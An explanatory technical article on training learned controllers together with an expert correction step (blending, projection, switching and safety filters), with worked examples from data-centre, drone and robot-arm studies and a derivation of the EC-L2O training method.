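# Training a learned controller together with the expert step that corrects it

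## The learner, the expert and the correction step

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that picks actions for a machine after training on data or in simulation. Operators of batteries, cooling plants and robots often place a trusted rule between the controller and the equipment. The controller is the *learner*, which proposes an action at each step. The *expert* is a hand-designed or verified policy that the operators trust. The *correction step* uses the expert to turn the learner's proposal into the action the equipment carries out. Other names for this step in the literature are calibration, robustification, shielding and filtering. How well the learner and expert perform together depends partly on whether the learner was trained with the correction step in place.

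Li, Yang and Ren (2022), in *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs*, simulated a data centre that helps to balance a small power grid running partly on wind and solar power. Each hour the grid falls short by some amount y, and the data centre cuts its consumption by x, for instance by turning off servers or postponing work, without knowing the later shortages. The penalty for each hour is ½(x − y)² for the mismatch, plus 5 times the squared change in the cut since the previous hour, because abrupt changes are hard on the equipment. The expert is an algorithm called R-OBD (regularized online balanced descent), which balances the present mismatch against the size of the change and has a proven limit on how badly it can do. The learner is a small neural network trained on 1,400 day-long sequences made from two months of weather records.

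Over nine later months, the network had a lower average cost than the expert, but its worst days were far worse. R-OBD had a very good worst case but a very large average cost.

Real plants have a similar layout. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system at Google in which neural networks predict, every five minutes, how possible actions would change energy use. The software sends the best actions to the site, where a local control system checks them against its own limits. Operators can hand the plant back to the on-site rules at any time. Cooling efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later, even though the engineers had deliberately narrowed the range in which the system could operate. (Whether this counts as reinforcement learning is less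 clear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it without a public primary source, and relies instead on two live experiments in commercial buildings, where the incumbent controller took over if no safe action remained.)

An expert may be trusted because of a proof or because it follows established practice. R-OBD has a theorem that bounds its worst case. The rule-based baseline in *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, follows an industry guideline, ASHRAE Guideline 36. Many operators would trust the guideline more than the theorem, although the guideline provides no worst-case bound.

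### States, policies and executed actions

The *state* is the information a decision depends on. In the simulated data centre it includes the present shortage and the previous hour's cut. The *action* is the new cut, the *cost* is the amount incurred in that hour, and a *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. A *problem instance* is one complete run, here a day of 24 hours. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formal version, a Markov decision process, in which the state and action together determine the cost and the probabilities of the next state. A good policy has a low expected total cost over all steps. The total matters because a large cut now can raise the next hour's cost.

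*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, a simulator or the real plant returns a cost and a new state, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to low total cost more likely. This works even when nobody can write down how actions change the state. When the cost formulas are known, as in the data-centre simulation, a more direct method is to compute how each weight in the network affects the day's total cost and adjust the weights to reduce it.

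Write s for the state, p = h(s) for the learner's proposal, and x for the executed action. Then

x = R(s, p),

where R is the correction step. A step at which x differs from p is an *intervention*. R often needs some memory, such as the cost so far and the cost the expert would have run up by itself, and s includes that memory. The letters vary from paper to paper. Control theorists often write x for the state, and work on reinforcement learning usually has a for the action.

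### Average cost and competitive ratio

*Average cost* is the expected total cost over the distribution of problem instances:

AVG(π) = E[cost(π, I)],

for a policy π and a random instance I. The *competitive ratio* compares the policy with the best plan made with full knowledge of the future, and takes the worst case:

CR(π) = the largest value, over all instances I, of cost(π, I) / cost(best plan, I).

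A controller with a low average cost can still have a high worst-case ratio, and vice versa. If the best plan costs 100 on each of a hundred days, an expert that costs 150 every day has an average cost of 150 and a worst-case ratio of 1.5. A network that costs 110 on 98 of those days and 1,000 on the other two has an average cost of 127.8 but a worst-case ratio of 10. The network is better for keeping the electricity bill down, but the expert is probably better if one bad day can damage the plant.

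The two measures also weigh days differently. On a quiet day when the best plan has a cost of 1, a controller with a cost of 20 has a ratio of 20, but the excess adds only 0.19 to the average over a hundred days. The competitive ratio also covers every possible instance, including unrecorded ones, so the worst ratio in a test set is only a lower bound on it. However, Rutten, Christianson and colleagues (2022) mention in *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* that the worst case may never happen, and that an algorithm with a better ratio may do no better in practice.

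The learner's worst case depends on its *prediction error* ρ, the sum of squared distances between its proposals and the best actions, divided by the best achievable cost. Suppose the data centre executes the network's proposals unchanged, and all of them match the best plan except one, which is off by δ. The linear effects cancel at the optimum, leaving an extra cost of δ²/2 for the mismatch and 5δ² for each of two jumps, one away from the plan and one back to it. The day therefore costs 10.5δ² more than the best plan, and the ratio of its cost to the best achievable cost is 1 + 10.5ρ. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the learner's competitive ratio grows at least linearly with ρ.

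For the same cost function, R-OBD's guaranteed ratio is about 3.7. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Optimization with Memory and Competitive Control* that no online algorithm can achieve a lower ratio for this kind of problem. The network's worst-case ratio therefore exceeds the expert's guaranteed ratio once ρ reaches about 0.26. That is a fairly small error, and ordinary training does not guarantee that ρ stays below it on an unusual day.

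### Four kinds of correction

Suppose that the expert would cut 4 units this hour.

In **blending**, the correction step executes a weighted mixture of the proposal and the expert's action. A *trust parameter* θ sets the weight on the proposal. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) applies a trust parameter to electric-vehicle charging stations with their own batteries.

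A **projection** step defines a set of allowed actions and executes the one closest to the learner's proposal. In *Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Feedback Delay*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) chose the set for a similar battery problem so that the total cost never exceeds (1 + λ) times the expert's, where λ is the *slack*.

A **switching** correction uses a rule to choose either the learner's proposal or the expert's action, and executes it without blending the two. The algorithm of Rutten and colleagues switches rarely enough to limit the penalty for changing over, but often enough to avoid getting stuck with the worse of the two.

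**Safety filtering.** The correction changes a proposal only when the proposal could lead to a forbidden state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists three main families of filters: those that simulate ahead, those that slow any approach to the edge of a known safe set, and those that compute in advance the largest set of states in which the system can stay safe.

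With invented settings, the four treat the same proposals as follows.

| Correction | Setting | Proposal of 8 becomes | Proposal of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | θ = 0.25 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Projection | allowed cuts run from 2 to 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Switching | 8 would break the cost budget, 5 would not | 4 | 5 |
| Safety filtering | a cut above 7 would overheat the servers | 7 | 5 |

Blending changes both proposals, so if 5 were the best possible cut, blending would make it worse, while the other three would leave it unchanged.

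The categories overlap, since a filter may project onto a set of safe actions or switch to a backup policy. The projections in this literature limit cost relative to the expert, whereas a safety filter only keeps the system out of forbidden states. A learner behind a perfect filter can therefore still incur a very high cost.

Mixing in a trusted policy does not guarantee good behaviour either. Shen, Wierman and Qu (2024), in *Combining Model-based Controller and ML Advice via Convex Reparameterization*, show that taking a weighted average of two controllers' actions can make even a simple linear system unstable, although each controller stabilizes it alone. They rewrite both controllers in a form in which averaging preserves stability.

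The definitions of the symbols also vary. In the table, θ is a share between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues define it as a ratio of two penalty weights in an optimisation problem, so it runs from zero, which gives the learner no weight, to infinity, which gives it full weight. *Robustified Learning for Online Optimization with Memory Costs* (Li, Yang and Ren, 2023) uses λ for the entire factor on the expert's cost, so its λ = 2 is a slack of 1. Both allow the corrected learner to cost up to twice as much as the expert.

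### Where the practice came from

One source of this approach is the study of online algorithms, which must make decisions before they see the whole input. Designers traditionally planned for the worst case, which often made the algorithms too conservative. Machine learning offered predictions that were usually good but came with no guarantee. In an early example from 2007, Mahdian, Nazerzadeh and Saberi studied online advertising, where a recommendation of unknown quality assigns each advertising slot to an advertiser. Choo, Jin and Shin (2025) improve on the 2007 result in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching*, and credit later work by Lykouris and Vassilvitskii with starting the surge of interest in online algorithms that use predictions.

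This literature treats the learner as a source of *black-box advice*, meaning that the algorithm receives a suggestion but no information about where it came from. *Consistency* measures the algorithm's performance when the advice is good, and *robustness* measures its performance however bad the advice is. Rutten and colleagues call an algorithm (1 + δ)-consistent if its competitive ratio is at most 1 + δ under perfect advice, and ζ-robust if the ratio never exceeds ζ. For problems that maximise a reward, Choo and colleagues invert the ratios, so higher is better, and measure consistency against what the advice would have earned.

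A crude way to get some of each is to toss a biased coin, follow the advice on heads and ignore it on tails. Choo and colleagues use this as the baseline to beat. Better algorithms still face a trade-off, and it can be severe. For the problems that Rutten and colleagues study, the best possible robustness bound grows exponentially as δ shrinks. With squared switching costs, as in the simulated data centre, it is impossible in general to beat R-OBD's ratio on perfect advice and also keep a finite ratio on arbitrarily bad advice. (Li and colleagues later found a condition under which their projection manages both.)

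Li and colleagues warn that good consistency may not produce good average performance. Consistency describes performance when the advice is perfect or is taken as the standard, whereas average performance depends on the imperfect proposals that a real network makes in ordinary use.

The black-box view is still common. Umenberger and Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, study a grid battery whose operator must weigh today's revenue against wear. The advice is an estimate of how much future revenue that wear will cost. Their algorithm is as robust as possible, subject to earning a total within a chosen factor 1 + ε of what following the advice would earn. They do not address how to train a model to produce the estimate.

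The other source is control engineering, where safety filters were developed to wrap around a controller. A filter that works for any proposed action is appealing because the engineer can replace the controller without proving safety again. This generality also makes it easy to ignore how the controller learned.

Neither tradition began with the question of how to train the learner, but some earlier work did address it. *Customizing ML Predictions for Online Algorithms*, published by Anand, Ge and Panigrahi in 2020, is one exception. On the control side, Oh and colleagues cite a good deal of earlier reinforcement learning behind shields and filters, much of it meant to prevent accidents during training. Still, Li and colleagues could fairly describe the design of the learner as an open problem when they studied online optimisation with switching costs in 2022.

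### Standalone and in-loop training

In *standalone training*, the engineer chooses the network's weights to minimise E[cost(h)], as if the equipment would execute the learner's proposals unchanged, and adds R afterwards. *In-loop training* minimises the cost of the corrected actions, E[cost(R∘h)], where R∘h means "apply h, then R". Li and colleagues write R⊕h for the pair with a standalone learner. The two pairs do the same computation at run time and differ only in the weights inside h. The projection papers call the two methods "robustification-oblivious" and "robustification-aware" training.

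Standalone training is convenient and was the default for a long time. However, the learner trains alone and then runs with its output corrected, and this mismatch can raise the average cost of the learner and expert together.

In-loop training can treat the correction as part of the environment, with no explicit signal to the learner that a correction exists. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy proposes an action, a filter returns the one to execute, and the policy learns from the reward that follows, with no safety term added to the reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains competing robots the same way, each with its own filter inside the simulator and no extra reward terms for overrides.

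The terms "agnostic", "oblivious" and "unaware" can mislead readers about how a policy was trained. Oh and colleagues call their policy "filter-agnostic" and write that it can train "entirely agnostic to the safety filter", but every action during training passes through the filter. The policy is agnostic only in that it receives no information about the filter and does not have to handle safety. The training is therefore in-loop, and their results do not support training a policy without a filter and adding one later. When a paper uses one of these terms, readers can check whether the costs or rewards used in training came from the proposals or from the corrected actions.

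## Why a policy trained alone does worse once it is corrected

The learner that is best without a correction may not be the best one with it. To put this exactly, let H be the *policy class*, the set of all policies that a given network can represent with some choice of weights. Standalone training aims for h₀, the member of H that minimises E[cost(h)]. In-loop training aims for h₁, the member of H that minimises E[cost(R∘h)]. Once the correction is in place, the operator pays E[cost(R∘h₀)] with the first learner and E[cost(R∘h₁)] with the second. Because h₀ also belongs to H, the search for h₁ includes it, so

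E[cost(R∘h₁)] ≤ E[cost(R∘h₀)].

This proof works for any cost, any expert and any of the four kinds of correction. However, it covers only exact minimisers and the average over the training distribution, and it allows the two sides to be equal. The gain from in-loop training depends on what R does to the proposals, which is easiest to see with small numbers.

### Example 1: blending

Suppose the best action is 10, the expert's action is 4, and the cost is the squared distance from 10. The correction replaces the policy's proposed action with the midpoint between that action and the expert's.

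A standalone learner proposes 10, which would give zero error if the equipment carried it out. The correction changes the proposal to 7, which gives a squared error of 9. For an in-loop learner, a proposal p gives a squared error of ((p + 4)/2 − 10)², which is zero at p = 16, so this learner proposes 16 and the equipment carries out 10.

With a general trust parameter θ, the proposal that compensates exactly is 4 + 6/θ. The less weight the correction gives the learner, the larger its proposal must be, reaching 28 at θ = 0.25. A limit on proposals can prevent full compensation. If the system accepts proposals only up to 12, the best executed action at θ = 0.5 is 8, with a squared error of 4. The learner may also be unable to predict the expert. Suppose the expert's action is 4 on half of the days and 8 on the other half, and nothing in the learner's input distinguishes them. The best single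 proposal at θ = 0.5 is then 14, which leads to an executed action of 9 or 11 and a squared error of 1 either way. The standalone proposal of 10 leads to 7 or 9, with an average squared error of 5, so partial compensation still helps.

The compensation works only while the correction stays in place. Without the correction, the proposal of 16 would have a cost of 36, while the standalone learner's 10 would have a cost of zero. Trained policies can show the same dependence in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, simulated a small drone flying a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250 for perfect tracking. One policy trained behind a safety filter scored 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) simulates three agents moving among four obstacles. A policy trained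 there behind a filter collided in 98.3 percent of episodes without it.

### Example 2: a shared budget

Now suppose the correction limits the learner's total deviation from the expert to 3 units over two steps. Each unit of deviation gains 1 at the first step and 5 at the second, and the learner can deviate by at most 3 units at either step. Standalone training finds the policy that is best without a correction, which deviates by 3 units at both steps and gains 3 + 15 = 18.

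With the correction in place, the first proposal fits within the budget, so it passes unchanged and uses the budget up. The correction then replaces the second proposal with the expert's action, and the total gain is 3. An in-loop learner follows the expert at the first step, deviates by 3 units at the second, and gains 15. No proposals can recover the full 18, because the plan that earns it exceeds the budget.

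A log of this run would show a single intervention, at step two. The harmful decision came at step one, where the correction changed nothing, so an engineer who studied only the overridden proposals would miss it. Training on each step's immediate corrected cost would miss it too, because a gain of 3 at step one scores better than no gain. The learner has to train on the total corrected cost over both steps, and its input has to include the remaining budget or at least the time.

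Projections that limit the total cost relative to the expert's can create the same problem, because a high-cost deviation in the morning may leave little of the allowed cost for a more valuable one in the afternoon.

### What the inequality leaves open

**Optimisation.** The inequality compares the best learners in H, but training may not find them, and the correction can make them harder to find. If a correction caps the action at 6, proposals of 7, 10 and 50 all lead to an executed action of 6 and the same cost, so the training algorithm gets no information about which way to adjust the proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing* and identifies it as a loss of information in the gradients that train the policy. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), aliasing across much of the action range early in training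 sometimes stopped learning altogether. The critic, a network that estimates how good each action is, gave every action the same value, so the policy had no basis for improving.

Running the correction during training is not always enough either. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what different reinforcement learning algorithms learn when the executed action can differ from the policy's choice. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. After each step, it updates the estimate for the executed action using the reward received and the highest estimate in the next state, even if the correction would replace the action with that estimate. Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates converge to the correct values for a world without the correction, so Q-learning arrives at the policy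 that is optimal on its own, despite having trained on corrected actions.

They demonstrate the effect in a small grid world with a bottle of whisky on the route to the goal. Drinking it gives a small reward but makes many of the later moves random. Q-learning learned to drink the whisky, while an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by the total reward they collect, learned to avoid it. The proof requires the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often, so it does not cover a strict projection that never lets some actions through. When the correction depends only on the state and the proposed action, a simple remedy is to record the proposed action in the training data instead of the executed one. The algorithm then treats the correction as part of the environment.

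**Generalisation.** The inequality applies to the training distribution. In Example 2, suppose that the second step always offers 5 per unit during training, but after deployment it does so on only one day in ten and otherwise offers nothing. The in-loop learner still waits, and now gains 1.5 on average. The standalone learner still spends its budget at once and gains 3. In-loop training has made the pair worse, because the learner adapted to a future that rarely arrives. (The bound that Li and colleagues prove on average cost includes a penalty for such shifts under either kind of training.)

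The worst-case ratio can rise even when the average falls. For the blending correction that Li and colleagues use, the proven upper bound on the competitive ratio rises in proportion to the prediction error ρ, which compares the learner's proposals with the best actions, regardless of what the equipment finally does. A learner that proposes 16 when the best action is 10 therefore has a large ρ, and a much weaker guarantee, even on a day when the executed actions are perfect. Li and colleagues warn that a learner trained only on the corrected cost may therefore produce very bad proposals.

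The operators in Example 1 chose the midpoint because they did not fully trust the learner, but in-loop training taught the learner to cancel the expert's influence. This lowers the cost on familiar days, so a pair's average cost is poor evidence of how much protection the expert still provides.

### Where the loss comes from

**Displaced actions.** The most direct loss occurs when the correction moves a good proposal to a worse action, as in Example 1. Li and colleagues tested this in the data-centre simulation. They took a network trained alone to minimise average cost and added either their blending correction or a rule that switches between the network and the expert. Both additions improved the worst-case ratio but made the average cost much higher than the uncorrected network's. When they raised the trust parameter to 5, which gives the network far more weight, the blended results moved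 back towards the network's own, as expected if displacement caused the increase.

Li and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to the corrections. These are designed around guaranteed ratios that are often loose, so they may perform worse in practice than they need to. Possible responses to displacement therefore include making the correction less intrusive as well as retraining the learner.

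A correction can also move the system into states the learner never saw in training. The data-centre network takes the previous hour's cut as an input. In standalone training that cut is always the network's own, but after deployment it is the corrected one, which may be a cut the network would never have chosen. The network's next proposal can then be poor, even if the correction step leaves it unchanged.

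Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this kind of loss on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned two vision-language-action models (networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements) on human demonstrations. The tasks were to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer. In every test an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the safety filter changed each movement only as much as needed to keep the arm clear of it.

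Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. With it, there were no collisions, but π0.5 completed far fewer tasks. Its successes fell from 6 in 20 runs to 1 with the sponge, and from 9 to 1 with the drawer. The other model, GR00T N1.5, had 8 successes instead of 14 with the drawer, but 8 instead of 7 with the sponge, so the filter does not always reduce successes. The figures without the filter include runs in which the arm completed the task after a collision, so a safe robot could not necessarily have matched them.

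Huang and colleagues then trained new versions on the same number of demonstrations, but many of the movements followed curved or offset paths. Training involved no filter or blocking obstacle. With the same filter at deployment, π0.5 now succeeded in 13 of 20 runs with the sponge and 15 with the drawer. They attribute this to the filter now pushing the arm into positions that the training data covered.

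This explanation is probably right but may be incomplete. In the sponge task without the filter, the π0.5 version trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80 percent of runs, while the original version never did. The filter therefore probably had less to correct, so some of the recovery may come from fewer interventions rather than better handling of them. In-loop training can help in both ways, because the learner practises in the states that corrected actions lead to and can learn which proposals avoid a correction.

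A learner that keeps heading for a forbidden region can make the system oscillate. The filter pushes the system back, the next proposal is safe and passes unchanged, and the system returns to the limit, where the filter pushes it back again. Control engineers call this *chattering*. It wastes movement and may weaken the safety guarantee, because the error limits of the filter's model of the machine may not hold under such rapid changes. Some of the robot policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* won fewer games after the researchers added a filter, partly because of frequent overrides like these.

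In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) reduced chattering on a real drone without retraining the controller. A standard safety filter picks the safe action closest to the controller's current proposal. Theirs simulates the controller's proposals over the next several steps and minimises the sum of the corrections, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. With a ten-step lookahead, the average swing near the boundary fell from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. When a learned controller and its correction step are mismatched, changing the correction step can therefore sometimes be easier than retraining the controller.

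These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one is present. Displacement is visible at the step where the correction intervenes. Unfamiliar states can lower performance many steps later, when the correction is not intervening. Chattering appears as rapid alternation in the executed actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure it by dividing the change in the control inputs at each step by the length of the step, summing the squares over the run, and taking the square root.

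### When in-loop training gains nothing

If the standalone optimum never triggers the correction, adding R changes neither its actions nor its cost. This is quite possible with a perfect safety filter, which Oh and colleagues define as one that prevents every unsafe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. A standalone learner that proposes only safe actions is unaffected by such a filter. Blending rarely leaves the standalone optimum unaffected, since it changes almost every proposed action.

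Oh and colleagues report a related pattern in training speed. In one of their simulated tasks, a small car drives to a goal among pillars, and the shortest route often avoids the pillars anyway. The filter sped up learning less in this task than in one where the reward for speed drew the car towards a wall.

A further condition is that the learner must be flexible enough to represent the corrected policy by itself. Suppose a very simple learner can propose only one number for all days, and the best action is 6 on half of the days and 10 on the rest. Standalone training picks 8, with an average squared error of 4. A filter that caps the action at 8 on the days when 6 is best never changes that proposal. In-loop training picks 10, which the filter reduces to 8 on those days and leaves unchanged on the rest, so the average squared error falls to 2. In-loop training does better here because the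 filter can treat the two kinds of day differently and the learner cannot. This is less likely to matter with a large network.

In-loop training may also gain nothing when the correction always intervenes. Suppose the best action is 10, the cost is again the squared distance from it, and the correction caps the action at 6. The standalone learner proposes 10 and the equipment carries out 6, so the cost is 16. The in-loop learner may propose 6, 10 or 50, and the result is the same. This holds when the action is a single number and the cost rises steadily on either side of the best action, provided that today's action does not affect later costs or a shared budget.

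When an action consists of two or more numbers, the closest allowed action may not be the best one. Suppose two machines would each ideally receive 2 units of power, but only 2 units are available in total. The penalty for a shortfall is its square, multiplied by nine for the second machine. A standalone learner proposes (2, 2). The projection gives both shortfalls equal weight, so it moves this proposal to the nearest allowed point, (1, 1), where the penalty is 1 + 9 = 10. The learner has to make up for that equal weighting, and an in-loop learner can do so by proposing (0.2, 1.8), which passes unchanged and has a penalty of 3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6.

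Finally, nothing can be gained if the correction ignores the proposal altogether, as blending does at θ = 0.

### A check before retraining

Before spending time on retraining, an engineer can check whether there is much performance to recover. The engineer runs the existing learner in a simulator twice on the same held-out instances, once with the correction and once without. The engineer records the average cost of each run and the *intervention rate*, the share of steps at which the expert intervenes.

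Adding the correction raises the expected cost by E[cost(R∘h₀)] − E[cost(h₀)]. If h₀ is the best uncorrected policy and H is flexible enough to contain the corrected policies too, no corrected policy can have a lower expected cost than h₀ alone, so this difference is also an upper limit on what in-loop training can gain. A trained network is never exactly optimal, so in practice the difference is a rough guide. The table applies it to the examples, with each loss measured from the best uncorrected result.

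| Example | Loss after correction, standalone learner | Loss after correction, in-loop learner | Gain from in-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint blending | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Shared budget | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Cap on a single action | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Two machines sharing power | 10 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

A small difference in cost therefore suggests that retraining would help little, but retraining may not help even when the difference is large. The cap, for example, has the largest loss in the table, and retraining does not reduce it.

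The intervention rate helps to explain the difference in cost. If the rate is close to zero and the costs are almost equal, the learner can probably stay as it is. A low rate with a large difference suggests that a few corrections are leading into unfamiliar states, or that the learner is spending a budget too early. A high rate with a small difference means the corrections are mostly harmless. Under blending, the rate is close to 100 percent whatever the learner does, so the average size of the correction is more useful. Running the expert alone is also useful, because if the corrected pair costs more than the expert, the operator can switch the learner off in the meantime.

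In a drone simulation by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a policy trained without the filter scored 222.1 on its own and 200.2 with the filter added, a drop of 21.9 points. The best policy trained with the filter scored 214.1 with it in place, recovering roughly two thirds of the drop. Its training also penalized corrections and started every flight from a safe position. Some of the remaining loss was probably unavoidable, because the researchers had set the position limits 5 percent inside the path the drone was supposed to follow, so no policy could track that path perfectly and satisfy the filter.

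## Training through a correction that blends two actions

Blending changes nearly every proposal, so a learner trained without the correction can perform worse at nearly every step. If the cost formulas are available, an engineer can treat the correction as one more layer of the network and train through it, as Li and colleagues do in EC-L2O ("expert-calibrated learning to optimize"). Reinforcement learning usually lacks these formulas, so it needs a different approach.

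### How EC-L2O chooses the executed action

At each step t, the system receives a context yₜ and executes an action xₜ, which incurs a cost of f(xₜ, yₜ) + c(xₜ, xₜ₋₁). The first term, f, depends on how well the action suits the context, and c is a switching cost for changing the action. Li and colleagues assume that f is never negative and has a curvature of at least m, and that c is a squared distance with a curvature between α and β. In the data-centre simulation, f is ½(x − y)² and c is five times the squared change in the cut, so m = 1 and α = β = 10.

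The network receives the context and the previous executed action, and proposes pₜ. The correction then executes the x that minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

f(x, yₜ) + λ₁c(x, xₜ₋₁) + λ₂c(x, vₜ) + λ₃c(x, pₜ).

Here vₜ is the action that minimises f alone. In the data centre, this action covers the whole shortage. The terms penalise, in order, a poor fit to the current context, a large change from the previous action, distance from vₜ, and distance from the proposal.

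Without the last term, this rule is R-OBD, the expert. R-OBD uses vₜ as a rough estimate of what the best plan would do, but vₜ ignores the switching cost. Li and colleagues add the proposal as a second estimate. The trust parameter is θ = λ₃/λ₁, so a higher θ keeps the executed action closer to the proposal. (Other weights give other known algorithms. With λ₁ = 1 and both λ₂ and λ₃ at zero, the rule simply minimises the present hour's total cost.)

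For the data centre, take λ₁ = 1, λ₃ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.136, a value explained below. The minimiser is then a weighted average:

xₜ = 0.136yₜ + 0.576xₜ₋₁ + 0.288pₜ.

If the shortage is 10, the previous cut was 4 and the network proposes 6, the data centre cuts 5.39. Without the last term, and with the other weights unchanged, it would cut 5.15. The correction moves about 29 percent of the way from 5.15 to the proposed 6, so θ = 0.5 on this scale corresponds to a share of 0.29 in the simple blending rule.

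### What the trust parameter does to the guarantee

Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the competitive ratio of the pair. With the best choice of λ₂, the limit is

1 + ½[√((1 + βθ/m)² + 4β²/(mα)) − (1 + βθ/m)] + (β/2)θρ,

where ρ is the learner's prediction error. The middle part falls as θ rises, because a good learner brings the pair closer to the best plan. The last part grows with θ, because a bad learner then does more damage.

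For m = 1, α = β = 10 and θ = 0.5, the term βθ/m is 5. The square root is √(36 + 40) ≈ 8.72, so the limit is 1 + ½(8.72 − 6) + 2.5ρ, or about 2.36 + 2.5ρ. At θ = 0 it is 3.70, the ratio of R-OBD alone. The learner therefore improves the guarantee while ρ is below (3.70 − 2.36)/2.5 ≈ 0.54. The best λ₂ is

λ₂ = (mλ₁/2β)[√((1 + βθ/m)² + 4β²/(mα)) + 1 − 2/λ₁ − βθ/m],

which gives 0.136 when λ₁ = 1. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of trust.

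| θ | Share of a change in the proposal that reaches the equipment | Limit on the competitive ratio | Better than R-OBD's guarantee while ρ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.70 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 3.00 + ρ | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.36 + 2.5ρ | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.20 + 25ρ | 0.10 |

As θ approaches zero, the threshold in the last column approaches 0.84. If ρ is above 0.84, no level of trust in the learner improves on R-OBD's guarantee for this cost function.

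The uncorrected network has a worst-case ratio of at least 1 + 10.5ρ, which exceeds the pair's limit of 2.36 + 2.5ρ once ρ is above 0.17. The pair has a better guarantee than either the network or the expert alone when ρ is between 0.17 and 0.54. Above 0.54, the expert alone has the best guarantee. The pair's limit rises without bound as ρ grows, so this correction cannot provide a fixed worst case for an operator who needs one.

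These weights also suit only one kind of guarantee, the competitive ratio. Li and colleagues prove a second result about *regret*, which here means the extra cost compared with a fully informed plan whose total switching cost must stay within a set limit. If λ₂ and λ₃ are small enough for the length of the run, the regret per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The weights that minimise the competitive ratio do not shrink with the length of the run. Whether any algorithm can achieve both the best ratio and vanishing regret was an open question even without a learner.

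### Differentiating the correction

Training requires knowing how each network weight affects the day's total cost. A weight affects the proposal, which affects the executed action, which affects the cost. The effect of the proposal on the executed action is hard to calculate because the correction is an optimisation problem and in general has no formula to differentiate. Li and colleagues instead differentiate the condition that the problem's solution must satisfy.

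At the minimum, the slope of the four-term sum is zero. In the data centre this means

(x − y) + 10λ₁(x − xₜ₋₁) + 10λ₂(x − y) + 10λ₃(x − p) = 0.

If p rises slightly, x has to move so that the left side stays at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to p gives

(1 + 10λ₁ + 10λ₂ + 10λ₃)(dx/dp) − 10λ₃ = 0.

With the weights above, dx/dp = 5/17.36 ≈ 0.29, so a one-unit change in the proposal moves the executed action by about 0.29 units. Differentiating with respect to the previous action instead gives 10/17.36 ≈ 0.58.

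When an action has several components, the sum in brackets becomes a matrix Z of second derivatives, and the answer becomes 2λ₃Z⁻¹Q, where the matrix Q defines the switching cost. Z always has an inverse because f and c both curve upwards.

The steps of the day also depend on each other, since each executed action is an input to the next correction and to the next proposal. For a network weight W,

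dxₜ/dW = 0.58(dxₜ₋₁/dW) + 0.29(dpₜ/dW),

and dpₜ/dW itself includes the effect of xₜ₋₁ on the network. Suppose that the later proposals stay fixed. Raising one proposal by a unit then raises the executed action by 0.29 in that hour, 0.17 in the next and 0.10 in the one after. The training algorithm works backwards along this chain, so it can trace a high cost in the evening to a proposal in the afternoon.

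Blending is easier to train through than a cap on the action, which can leave the algorithm without a gradient. With blending, every proposal has some effect as long as θ is above zero, although at θ = 0.2 the effect is only 0.13. The derivation assumes that the executed action lies inside the permitted range. If the action is at a limit, such as the most power the data centre can shed, a small change in the proposal may again have no effect.

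Li and colleagues considered two ways of avoiding the derivation. One is to estimate the gradient by trying many slightly different proposals, but this takes a lot of computation when every hour depends on the previous one. The other is to train a second network to imitate the correction and differentiate that network instead. This also needs many samples, and the network's gradients may be wrong.

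### Why the loss has two parts

As in the midpoint example, a network trained only on the corrected cost can learn to exaggerate its proposals. Suppose again that the shortage is 10 and the previous cut was 4, but the best cut is now 8. At θ = 0.5, the network has to propose about 15 for the executed cut to be 8.

That proposal is 7 units from the best action, a squared distance of about 50. If the best plan for the day has a cost of 100, this hour adds 0.5 to ρ and about 1.25 to the limit on the competitive ratio. Two such hours raise the limit above R-OBD's 3.70, even if the executed actions are perfect in both. The weaker guarantee is justified because a network that habitually proposes exaggerated actions can do a lot of harm on a day when they are exaggerated in the wrong direction.

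EC-L2O therefore trains on a weighted sum:

μE[max(ρ − ρ̄, 0)] + (1 − μ)E[cost(R∘h)].

The first part penalizes only the amount of prediction error above a threshold ρ̄, so the network can still exaggerate a little without penalty. The second part is the corrected cost. Only the corrected cost counts at μ = 0, while at μ = 1 the network learns to imitate the best plan and the correction has no influence on training.

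Li and colleagues write that this training needs no labels, meaning no worked-out answers for the network to copy. That is true of the cost term, but the penalty compares each proposal with the best plan, so someone has to compute that plan for every training day. This is feasible for past days because all their contexts are on record. The two terms also have different units, since ρ is a ratio and the cost is not. A value of μ that works at one plant may therefore be a poor choice at another where the costs are ten times larger.

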